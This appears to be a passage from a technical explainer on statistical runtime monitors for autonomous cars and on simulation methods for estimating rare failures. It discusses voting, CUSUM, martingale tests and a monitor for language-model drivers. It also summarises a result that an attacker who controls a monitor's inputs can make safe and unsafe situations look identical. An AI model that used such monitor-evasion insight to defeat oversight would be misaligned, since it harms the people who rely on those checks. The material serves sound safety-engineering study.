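5. Repeat the test on new trips after each retraining of the driving function. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the driving function and monitor together after every change. Old crash recordings can show whether a change to the monitor has broken something, but they contain the hazards of the old driving function, not the new one.

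The last step requires a lot of simulated driving. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57, engineers need about 95 independent hazards from each version. To detect a drop from 0.99 to 0.98, which doubles the crash rate if the hazard rate stays the same, they need about 2,300 from each. If the driving function causes one hazard per million kilometres, they would have to simulate about 2.3 billion kilometres for every version, unless they can steer the simulation towards hazards.

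## Raising an alarm from a sequence of frames

Even a good detector makes isolated errors, so engineers usually add a rule that combines several frames rather than let the car brake on one. Below, a flag is a warning from a single frame, and an alarm is the decision to trigger the fallback. Combining frames helps only as far as each new frame adds information, and it always takes time.

### Voting over recent frames

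Under k-of-n voting, the monitor raises an alarm if at least k of the last n frames are flagged. Suppose the example car's detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames. If false flags are independent, the probability that three given consecutive harmless frames are all flagged is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶, and a rule requiring three flags in a row causes an unnecessary stop about once every 28 hours.

If each false flag is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability that three consecutive frames are all falsely flagged is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.008. An hour of harmless driving then contains 36 bursts of false flags, and 29 of them last at least three frames. Waiting for a third consecutive flag before stopping the car therefore prevents only about a fifth of the unnecessary stops.

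Voting also affects misses. Suppose the detector misses 1% of hazardous frames, with the same persistence of 0.9, and the alarm must come within the five frames in which the example car can still brake. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | False alarm at a given frame, independent | False alarm at a given frame, bursts | Missed hazard, independent | Missed hazard, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
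| Any single flag | 10⁻² | 0.010 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0066 |
| 3 of the last 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0097 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0097 |
| 3 in a row | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0081 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

When errors are independent, raising an alarm after three flags in five frames is an excellent compromise between catching hazards and avoiding false alarms. Requiring three flags in a row is much worse at catching hazards, because a single miss in the middle frame prevents the alarm. When errors come in bursts, both rules perform about as badly as raising an alarm on a single flag. Three of five is then slightly worse than a single flag at catching hazards and barely reduces false alarms.

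### What waiting costs

Engineers could restore the one-in-a-million figure by requiring more flags in a row, but the alarm would come later. The table shows how far the car travels between the first flag and the alarm if the rule requires k flags in a row and false flags persist with probability 0.9.

| Flags required in a row | Probability of a false run | False alarms per hour | Metres at 50 km/h | Metres at 130 km/h |
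|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0081 | 29 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 14 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 0.0005 | 1.7 | 40 | 105 |
| 89 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 | 122 | 318 |

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and starts braking even 2.8 metres too late is still moving at about 24 km/h when it reaches the obstacle.

The tolerable delay in raising an alarm depends on how much room the car has. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) sorts situations into three grades by how close a vehicle is to breaking a safe-distance rule. In the safest grade, the vehicle can misjudge its risk for two cycles before it breaks the rule. In the middle grade it can do so for one cycle, and in the most dangerous grade it cannot misjudge its risk at all. If a misjudgement has a 0.9 probability of continuing from each cycle to the next, one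 that begins in the safest grade has an 81% chance of lasting into a third cycle.

A fixed voting window therefore suits only some situations. Engineers can sample more often, but the monitor must then finish each check sooner. The paper also points out that a single sampling interval has to work for every speed and acceleration in the operational design domain.

The window also adds delay. In Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, the monitor reconstructs the system's state from L samples and gets the state as it was L − 1 steps earlier. With ten frames, the example car's information would be 0.9 seconds old, and at 50 km/h the car would travel 12.5 metres in that time.

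### Moving averages and cumulative sums

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes-or-no flag, and a moving average smooths the scores. For independent frames, averaging ten scores reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 32% of its single-frame value. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring scores and falls off geometrically with distance, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to 85%.

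A threshold set for independent frames is far too low when the scores are correlated. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, and engineers set the threshold so that the average of ten independent scores from harmless frames would exceed it 0.13% of the time. If the scores are correlated, the average exceeds it about 13% of the time. To reduce noise as much as averaging ten independent scores does, the monitor would have to average 180 correlated ones. That takes 18 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 250 metres.

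A long average also reacts slowly, because it mixes the first frames of a hazard with the quiet frames before it. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, discards the quiet period. It adds up the evidence and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − r)

Here zₜ is the score of frame t and r is an allowance subtracted in every frame. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, an hour of quiet driving would build up a large negative total, which the scores from a new hazard would have to cancel before S could reach h.

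Suppose z is 1 for a flagged frame and 0 otherwise, r is 0.2 and h is 2. Each flag then adds 0.8 to the sum and each clear frame subtracts 0.2. If the sum starts at zero, three flags within five frames are enough to raise an alarm, as are four within ten or five within fifteen. The sum reaches h sooner when flags are close together than when they are spread out, and the method needs no fixed window.

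If 1% of harmless frames carry independent false flags, this CUSUM raises a false alarm roughly every four hours. If the flags instead have a persistence of 0.9, it raises about 29 an hour, because three consecutive false flags are enough to trigger it. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by counting a repeated flag only for what it adds to the one before, as with the belief in a hidden-state filter. They can also set the threshold h using recorded drives with the frames in their original order.

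### Multiplying the evidence

Martingale tests can limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole drive, however often the monitor checks. The monitor starts with evidence M₀ = 1 and multiplies it by a factor E in each frame:

Mₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ

A factor above 1 is evidence that something is wrong, and a factor below 1 is evidence against this. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm, so α = 0.05 gives a threshold of 20.

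The argument for this threshold is short. Suppose nothing is wrong and each factor averages at most 1, given everything observed so far. The expected value of M can then never rise above 1. Now stop the process when M first reaches 1/α, or after T frames if it never does. The expected value at the stopping time is still at most 1. Since M is never negative, the cases in which it reached 1/α contribute at least P(alarm) × 1/α to that expected value. So P(alarm) × 1/α ≤ 1, and the probability of an alarm is at most α. This holds for every T, which gives Ville's inequality:

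P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The result requires three things to hold when nothing is wrong:

1. Every factor is zero or greater.
2. The monitor fixes its rule for turning the next frame into a factor before it sees that frame.
3. Given the whole history up to that point, the expected value of the next factor is at most 1.

None of these requires independent frames, but the third is easy to violate by accident because engineers often know only the average over all frames.

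Suppose the monitor multiplies the evidence by 20 for each flagged frame and by 0.808 for each clear one. If 1% of safe frames are falsely flagged, the average factor is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.808 = 1. If the flags are independent, a threshold of 1,000 limits the probability of a false alarm to 0.1% for the whole drive. But if each false flag is followed by another with probability 0.9, the expected factor straight after a flag is about 18. The probability that the evidence reaches 1,000 during a long drive is then over 10%, more than 100 times the limit for independent flags.

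To repair the test, engineers can use different factors after a flag, say 1.05 for another flag and 0.55 for a clear frame. Their expected value is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the bound is valid again. If the evidence starts at 1, a burst now needs 81 more flags after the first to reach 1,000, during which the car travels another 112 metres at 50 km/h. A larger factor for the first flag would shorten the wait, but the evidence would then shrink faster in every clear frame. A monitor that waits 112 metres is useless for emergency braking, so engineers would need a detector whose false flags look less like a real hazard.

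### Conformal martingales

The factors in a conformal martingale are calculated from ranks. The monitor scores how strange each frame looks and calculates a p-value, the share of calibration frames at least as strange. A p-value of 0.01 puts the frame among the strangest 1%. If calibration frames and new frames are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the sequence is equally likely, the p-values (with ties broken at random) are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A factor such as 0.5/√p then averages 1. It equals 5 at p = 0.01 and 0.5 at p = 1.

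Driving frames are not exchangeable, because strange frames occur next to other strange frames. Suppose tunnels make up 1% of the calibration frames and look stranger than all the others. Every tunnel frame then has a p-value of at most 0.01, so ten tunnel frames, or one second of driving, multiply the evidence by at least 5¹⁰, nearly ten million. The resulting alarm correctly rejects exchangeability, but it gives no reason to brake, because the driving function has seen many tunnels.

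Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used conformal martingales in an early detector for driving. For each frame, a generative network drew several random variants, and the detector multiplied the evidence from them. A CUSUM then accumulated the logarithm of this product from frame to frame. They tested the detector on simulated emergency braking and on a network that steered a simulated car, and reported few false alarms and short detection delays.

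The variants drawn from one frame share whatever is odd about that frame, so they cannot replace independent frames. Ville's inequality also no longer applies when a CUSUM is added across frames, so engineers have to choose the CUSUM's threshold by experiment.

### Auditing a safety certificate during a run

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, when nothing is wrong, has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. The product Mₜ above is one example. Because the bound at each step is conditional on the history, the frames do not need to be exchangeable, but engineers do need a statement about the next step that should hold whatever happened before.

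A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. By the same argument as in Ville's inequality, the probability that a system starting in state x₀ ever becomes unsafe is at most B(x₀). Engineers often train a neural network to serve as B, but it may increase on average when the road or weather differs from the training conditions.

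Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test that promise during a run. If δ is the change in B over one step, their factor is:

E = 1 + λδ

The betting fraction λ determines how strongly the evidence responds to a change. The monitor chooses it before the step, and it must lie between 0 and 1/B so that the factor cannot become negative. If B is expected not to rise, the expected factor is at most 1, whatever the history.

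A fixed rule with λ = 1/B gives M = B(now)/B(start), so the monitor tracks only how much B has grown. With α = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.2, it raises the alarm only when B reaches 4, although a state with B = 1 may already be unsafe. The researchers' adaptive rule instead sets λ from recent changes in B, giving older changes less weight, and sets λ to zero when B has recently been falling.

They compared the two rules on small simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each. The table shows the results for α = 5%. The last column gives the share of starting states from which the monitor raised an alarm in more than 5% of runs.

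| Test | Rule for λ | Highest alarm rate from any start | Starts with alarm rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, valid certificate | Fixed | 4.8% | 0% |
| | Adaptive | 0.9% | 0% |
| System 2, valid certificate | Fixed | 0% | 0% |
| | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| System 2, disturbed from step 100 | Fixed | 100% | 18.1% |
| | Adaptive | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| System 3, certificate wrong from the start | Fixed | 69.4% | 24.0% |
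| | Adaptive | 96.3% | 79.0% |

Both rules stayed within the false-alarm limit, and the adaptive rule detected the broken certificates from many more starting states. The main comparison omits CUSUM on the grounds that it needs calibration runs and this method does not. The experiments therefore do not show how much detection speed engineers give up for the guarantee.

An alarm here is evidence against the certificate, not necessarily evidence of danger. In the disturbed version of System 2, alarms occurred in 47% of runs, yet no run became unsafe. A car that braked on those alarms would often stop unnecessarily, even though every alarm would count as statistically correct. In System 3, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs from 43% to 23%.

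The researchers also tested a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, which they disturbed by rotating its commands or pushing its hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 disturbed runs without the alarm, and in 19 when the alarm could stop it. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the method had accumulated enough evidence. The arm completed its task in about 6% of disturbed runs with or without the stop.

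These robot results used a threshold that started low and rose during the run. This favours early alarms but weakens the guarantee, and with α = 10% the limit on false alarms rises to about 27% per run. With this threshold, 11% of disturbed runs still left the workspace, compared with 22% with a constant threshold and 36% with one that started high and fell. Cao and colleagues prove that any preset threshold that drops below 1/α loses the guarantee for some evidence process.

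The guarantee covers one run, and the evidence resets to 1 at the start of the next. If a car restarted the test every 400 frames, or 40 seconds, a 5% limit would allow up to 4.5 false alarms an hour. To allow at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours on average, engineers would have to divide that allowance among 90,000 restarts, which raises the threshold from 20 to 90,000. If a hazard makes the evidence grow by 10% per frame, the alarm then comes after 120 frames instead of 32, and a car at 50 km/h travels 167 metres before the alarm instead of 44.

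Dependence can still cause problems through the certificate. The paper's system model assumes that disturbances are independent from step to step, but a crosswind may last for 20 seconds. While it blows, the expected value of B may rise even if it does not rise on average over all weather. The monitor may then raise an alarm that is not false under the theory, because the condition fails given the history. To avoid this, engineers have to include the wind in the state or train B on persistent disturbances.

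*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also limits the probability of any false alarm across all sampling times, using observations at fixed intervals. An alarm counts as false if the certificate's expected value, after a correction, has not yet risen over any completed interval. Checking that the certificate's values stay within their permitted range is easier, because a single value outside the range proves a violation, so this check causes no false alarms. For the harder condition on expected value, the paper guarantees only the false-alarm limit, and the monitor's accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

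### Logical rules over recent frames

Some driving functions are language models that take images and text and output a driving action. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such models that combines frames with logical rules. For each frame, the monitor describes the detected road users in simple statements, such as "a cyclist ahead is approaching". Rules link these statements to constraints such as "slow down or stop".

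A second set of rules covers the last four steps. Each rule has a weight, which the monitor adds to a total each time the recent history satisfies the rule. The probability of a set of constraints is proportional to the exponential of its total. If the model's action violates the resulting constraints, GuardAD adds a written instruction to the model's input and queries the model again.

Repetition can distort this sum too. Suppose a rule with weight 0.5 supports the constraint "slow down". One match multiplies the odds of the constraint by 1.6, and four matches multiply them by 7.4. If a shadow looks like a cyclist for four steps, the sum counts one mistake four times. Weights fitted to whole sequences could allow for this, unlike weights chosen for single steps.

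On a benchmark of accident recordings, GuardAD reduced the average accident rate of three driving models from 69% to 37%, while three other safeguards reduced it by about 5 percentage points on average. Road users who appeared suddenly caused 12.7% of accidents with GuardAD and 21.0% with the closest competitor. The language model GPT-4o produced these rates by reading the driving models' answers and judging whether they would lead to an accident, so they are not crash counts. When another language model judged the answers, the average fell from 76% to 41%.

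Zhang and colleagues also report a 45.6% improvement in success rate in closed-loop CARLA simulation, which is more relevant to a car. Needing a second answer is still a concern, because GPT-4o has to write the instruction before the driving model can process the images again. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres for each second this takes.

### Limits on missed alarms and on overall risk

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly. To limit misses, engineers need examples of faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives this bound for a monitor calibrated on such examples:

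P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

Here δ is the chosen miss rate, N is the number of calibration examples, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the calibration faults and its probability under the real faults. With δ = 5%, 99 examples and identical distributions, the limit is 6%. If TV is 0.2, the limit rises to 26%. The calculation uses one moment per run, so N is the number of runs, not frames. TV is hard to estimate because engineers would need a sample of the real faults they are trying to anticipate.

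A monitor can also fail by raising a correct alarm too late. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) models the monitor as a random sensor with measured miss and false-alarm rates and a measured distribution of delays, and derives an upper limit on the probability of failure over a finite period. Al-Eryani says the paper assumes the errors are "stochastic and characterisable". This requires the errors to have measurable rates but does not specify whether successive errors are independent.

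The difference is large if engineers start from per-frame miss rates. Suppose the period contains 100 hazards, each giving the monitor five frames, and the monitor misses 1% of frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the risk of missing at least one hazard would be about 10⁻⁸. With a persistence of 0.9, the monitor misses each hazard with probability 0.0066, so the risk over 100 independent hazards is about 48%.

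Engineers can avoid this assumption by measuring misses per hazard and counting late alarms as misses. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the individual miss probabilities, even if the misses depend on one another. If 100 hazards each have a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁵, the probability of missing at least one is at most 10⁻³. Like coverage, the per-hazard rate is valid only for the mix of hazards on which engineers measured it.

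No such rate exists for deliberate interference. Al-Eryani shows that an attacker who controls enough of a monitor's inputs can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings, so neither a longer window nor a different threshold can separate them. The monitor must then either treat those readings as unsafe, which causes unnecessary stops, or obtain a reading that the attacker cannot influence.

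## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run a drive repeatedly, with new sensor errors and new behaviour by other road users each time. The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, runs many drives under realistic random conditions and counts the failures. Fog, feedback or tracking errors can create any form of temporal dependence within a run without invalidating the estimate, as long as the runs are independent of one another. The drawback is that estimating the rate of rare failures takes many runs.

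### The cost of counting failures

If a run fails with probability P, the relative error of a count over N runs (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by P) is:

relative error = √((1 − P) / (N × P))

Estimating a failure probability of P = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes about N = 10⁸ simulation runs, of which about 100 end in failure. At 20 seconds of computing per run, one computer would need about 63 years.

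*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) checks its method against a sample of true failures. One of its test systems is a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Each run took only about 0.02 seconds, but collecting the sample took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

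A test without failures is also weak evidence. After N failure-free runs, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability per run, P, is below about 3/N.

### Importance sampling over whole drives

Importance sampling makes unlucky events more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Call every random input to the run a disturbance, such as a sensor error or another driver's sudden braking. Let d(x | s) be the realistic probability of disturbance x in state s, and let q(x | s) be the probability that the simulator uses instead, called the proposal. Each run of T steps gets a weight:

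w = [d(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] × [d(x₂ | s₂) / q(x₂ | s₂)] × … × [d(x_T | s_T) / q(x_T | s_T)]

The estimate of P is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. A failing run that is 50 times more likely under the proposal than in reality counts as one fiftieth of a failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows why only the disturbances appear in the weight. The car's decisions and the physics have the same probabilities under both distributions, so those probabilities cancel. Engineers can thus treat the driving function as a black box. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives some probability to every failing run that could occur in reality.

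The two-state chain for bursts of misses works as a disturbance model. With x = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, the example car's monitor misses all five critical frames with probability 0.0066, and estimating this within 10% takes about 15,000 runs of plain simulation. Suppose the proposal starts with a miss half the time and continues a burst with probability 0.95. About 41% of runs now fail, each with a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.9/0.95)⁴ = 0.0161. Multiplying the failure rate by this weight gives 0.0066 again, and about 150 runs give the same accuracy.

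This works well because only five steps matter and every failing run has the same weight. Over long drives, the weights can degenerate. Each ratio d/q averages exactly 1 under the proposal, so its second moment, the average of its square, measures how much it varies. Suppose the second moment is 1.05 in every step. Over 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten frames per second, the second moment of the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, about 17,000. As a rough guide, the variance of a weighted average grows by the same factor, so 10,000 weighted runs give less information than one ordinary run.

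Even a small change to the distribution of sensor errors can concentrate much of the total weight in a few runs. If the errors are normally distributed, shifting their mean by 0.22 standard deviations at every step gives each step's weight a second moment of 1.05. After 200 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.008, although the expected weight is 1. About half of the total weight comes from one run in a thousand. If the sample contains no such runs, the estimate is too low, and there is no sign of the error in the other runs.

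The factor of 17,000 applies to averages over all runs. For a failure probability, the variation in weights among the runs that fail matters instead, so a good proposal leaves most steps unchanged. Changing only 20 of the 200 steps by the same amount gives a second moment of 2.7. It is hard to know which steps to change and in which states. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents that produce long sequences of outputs.

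### Computing the best proposal

The ideal proposal distribution produces only failing runs, each as often as it occurs among real failures. Every run then has a weight equal to the failure probability P, so a single run is enough to estimate P exactly. Finding such a proposal over all possible drives seems infeasible, because the number of drives grows exponentially with their length.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, showed that a Markov assumption simplifies the search. Suppose the disturbance depends only on the current state, and the state and disturbance together determine the next state s′. Let v(s) be the probability of failure from state s. The best proposal is then:

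q(x | s) = d(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

The sampling distribution q scales the probability d of each disturbance in proportion to v(s′), the probability of failure from the state s′ it leads to. The ratio d/q at each step is v(s)/v(s′), where s is the state before the disturbance. When these ratios are multiplied over a failed run, every value of v cancels except the first and the last. The last is 1 because the run has failed, so the product is v at the start of the run, which is P.

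For example, the pedestrian crossing modelled earlier as a joint chain had a crash probability of 0.0131. The best proposal misses the pedestrian at the early look in 91.46% of runs instead of 30%, and misses her at every close look. A run with an early miss has a weight of (0.3/0.9146) × 0.2² = 0.0131. A run with an early detection has a weight of (0.7/0.0854) × 0.2⁴, which is also 0.0131.

The recipe requires v, but the value of v at the start is the number engineers are trying to estimate. If there are few enough states, dynamic programming can compute v by working backwards from the failures, which makes simulation unnecessary. The recipe is still useful because even a rough estimate of v can guide the simulator.

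Corso and colleagues tested this on a car turning left across traffic. With positions and speeds rounded to 15 values each, one vehicle has 900 states and a pair has 810,000. Five vehicles would have about 6 × 10¹⁴ states, so they solved each pair separately and trained a neural network to combine the solutions. They also let only one other vehicle deviate in each step, which excludes crashes that need two drivers to deviate at once.

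| Sampling method | Runs that crashed, two cars | Runs that crashed, five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Approximate dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

Making all disturbances equally likely also produced more crashes, but through far less plausible behaviour. An exact v would have made every run crash if a crash was possible from its starting point, so the approximation of v was still rough. The percentages are crash rates in the altered simulation, and Corso and colleagues left an accurate estimate of the real crash probability to future work.

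Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer proposed a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution of disturbances. In each round, the algorithm draws new runs, chooses which to keep based on how likely they are in reality and how close they come to failing, and refits the network to those runs. Near misses get partial credit because early rounds may contain no failures.

The evaluation used four problems with failure probabilities between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repetitions. In the crosswalk problem, a car approaches a pedestrian while disturbances affect her movement and the car's perception of her over 100 steps. The table gives the average size of the error relative to the true value.

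| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning method | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The "true" values come from ten million plain simulation runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain only about 196 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%. The new method's actual error may therefore be slightly lower or higher than the reported 6%.

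### The cross-entropy method and its blind spots

The cross-entropy method is older and simpler. It starts with a family of distributions, such as bell curves with adjustable means and widths, and repeats three steps:

1. Simulate runs from the current proposal.
2. Keep the share of runs that came closest to failure, for example the worst 20%.
3. Fit the family to those runs, using their weights, and make the result the new proposal.

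After several rounds, the proposal concentrates on failures, though possibly on only some of them. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but in tests by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way. The estimate was 54% too low, about what one would expect from missing one of two equally common failures. The ten repetitions differed by only about five percentage points, so repeating the test would have made an engineer more confident in the wrong estimate.

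The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because a bell curve gives some probability to every disturbance, but a fall to the other side is so rare under this proposal that 50,000 runs may never contain one. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar distortion in driving, where the cross-entropy method sampled a rare type of failure too often in one scenario and two other groups of failures too rarely.

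Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, tried to give the cross-entropy method a better family of distributions. They used a normalizing flow, a neural network that reversibly maps complicated data onto a simple bell curve, and searched for failures in the simpler space. For a racing car drifting round a corner, the estimate with the flow was 4% too low and varied by about one percentage point between trials, compared with 66 points without the flow. For an F-16 fighter that must pull out of a dive, the estimate with the flow was 61% too low, although 20 trials agreed to within about 0.1 points.

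The flow also has to learn from simulated data. The F-16 training set contained a million dives, and at a failure probability of 0.43%, about 4,300 of them would have failed. Counting those failures would have estimated the probability with a relative error of about 1.5%. The flow makes more sense if engineers can reuse it when their definition of failure changes, an advantage the study points out.

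The other study, *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), reduced the number of parameters to estimate. A normal distribution over 202 disturbances has 20,503 variances and covariances, and each round had only about 2,000 selected runs for estimating them. The study's proposal distribution instead describes each group of failures by eight main directions of variation. On a vibrating system with 200 disturbances, its estimate of the failure probability was within 0.4% of the true value on average, while normal distributions with full covariance gave estimates near zero.

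The same study's F-16 test is closer to the problem of clustered errors. The roll and pitch sensors drifted, so each error was the previous error plus a small random change. After about 69,000 runs, the low-rank estimate was 49% too low on average, with a spread of 62 percentage points. Plain counting with as many runs would have had an error of about 15%. Persistence may not be the reason, since the F-16 also has two separate ways to fail and more complicated dynamics than the vibrating system. Even so, the good results on the other problems don't show that the method works when sensor errors persist.

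### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no weights. It writes a rare probability as a product of larger ones, using a score for how close a run came to failure. If the score is the smallest gap to another road user:

P(crash) = P(gap < 5 m) × P(gap < 3 m, given gap < 5 m) × … × P(crash, given the last gap)

The method first simulates N ordinary runs and discards those that never come within five metres. It then copies the remaining runs until there are N again, restarts each copy partway through with new random disturbances, and repeats the selection with a three-metre threshold. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a version that chooses the thresholds as it goes by discarding a fixed fraction of the runs at each level.

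Suppose a probability of 10⁻⁶ splits into six levels of 10% each. If the runs at every level were independent, 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. Direct simulation would need about 10⁸ runs for the same error. But the copies are not independent, because many share the same ancestor and so the same first half of the drive. The real error is therefore larger, and engineers should measure it by repeating the whole procedure.

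*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses splitting to estimate the probability that a car with simulated perception errors violates driving rules. It argues that splitting, unlike adaptive importance sampling, is certain to converge to the true probability as the number of runs grows.

Rare conditions that last for the whole run can be missed at any practical number of runs, because a copy that restarts halfway through a drive keeps the weather it began with. If one drive in 10,000 has blinding glare, there is a 58% chance that none of the 5,400 initial runs has it, and restarting them will not produce it. The gap to a stationary lorry can also be a misleading score. It shrinks in every approach, whether or not the monitor has detected the lorry, so it does not indicate danger until very late. The number of frames since the last detection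 would be a better score.

Importance sampling handles lasting conditions easily, because it can draw the condition once at the start of the run. If one hazard in 1,000 blinds the monitor completely, the simulator can blind it in half the runs and give those runs a weight of 0.002. Estimating the risk from blinding to within 10% then takes about 100 runs, compared with 100,000 for plain simulation. Splitting can handle the remaining, shorter disturbances.

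### A guaranteed bound

An estimate from importance sampling can look stable and be wrong, so a guaranteed upper limit would be valuable. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived one in April 2026. Their proposal draws a share α of the samples from a distribution that targets failures and the rest from the realistic one. This is a defensive mixture, and it keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − α). If z is the average contribution per run (the run's weight if it fails, zero otherwise) and V is the variance of these contributions, then with probability at least 1 − β:

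P ≤ z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

The bound holds for any finite number of independent runs. In a simulated braking test with a failure probability of about 0.8%, it approached the true value faster than the standard bound for plain counting. For a small drone with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain counting.

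Both failures are common by the standards of road safety. The formula protects against overconfidence, but its last term dominates for very rare failures. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that term is about 17/N, so the bound cannot fall to 10⁻⁶ without about 17 million runs, however good the proposal is. Plain simulation reaches the same bound after three million runs if none of them fails.

Dietrich and colleagues sampled only the starting conditions of each run, so each weight was a single ratio. For disturbances that occur throughout a drive, engineers would have to choose between the two distributions once per run, because choosing separately at each of 200 steps with α = 0.15 would raise the limit on the weight from 1.18 to about 10¹⁴.

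### Finding failures without estimating their probability

Some methods search for failures without estimating how likely they are. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error, to choose the disturbance at each step. The reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The program therefore learns to cause failures through the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find. This is useful for debugging, but the search tends to converge on a single type of failure.

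Diffusion-based failure sampling, from the study by Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, is designed to find a variety of failures. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, as image generators do. In this method, the model generates whole sequences of disturbances with a requested degree of danger. The algorithm simulates each sequence, measures how close it comes to failure, and retrains the model on the more dangerous ones until the model can generate failures directly.

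The study compared the methods by the share of generated runs that failed and the share of true failures that had a generated failure nearby.

| Method | Lunar lander: runs that failed | Lunar lander: true failures represented | F-16: runs that failed | F-16: true failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
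| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in nine runs out of ten, nearly always in the same way. The lander's actual failure rate is about one in two million runs, so the failure rates in the table do not measure how safe the systems are. To estimate a failure probability with any of these generators, engineers would have to use it as a proposal distribution and calculate an importance weight for every run.

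### A test on a commercial truck

Until July 2026, these methods had mostly been tested on simple driving software. That month, Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics applied two of them to a commercial trucking system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Along the road, the noise has a standard deviation of one metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or two metres at 50 metres. The sideways noise is much smaller.

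| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

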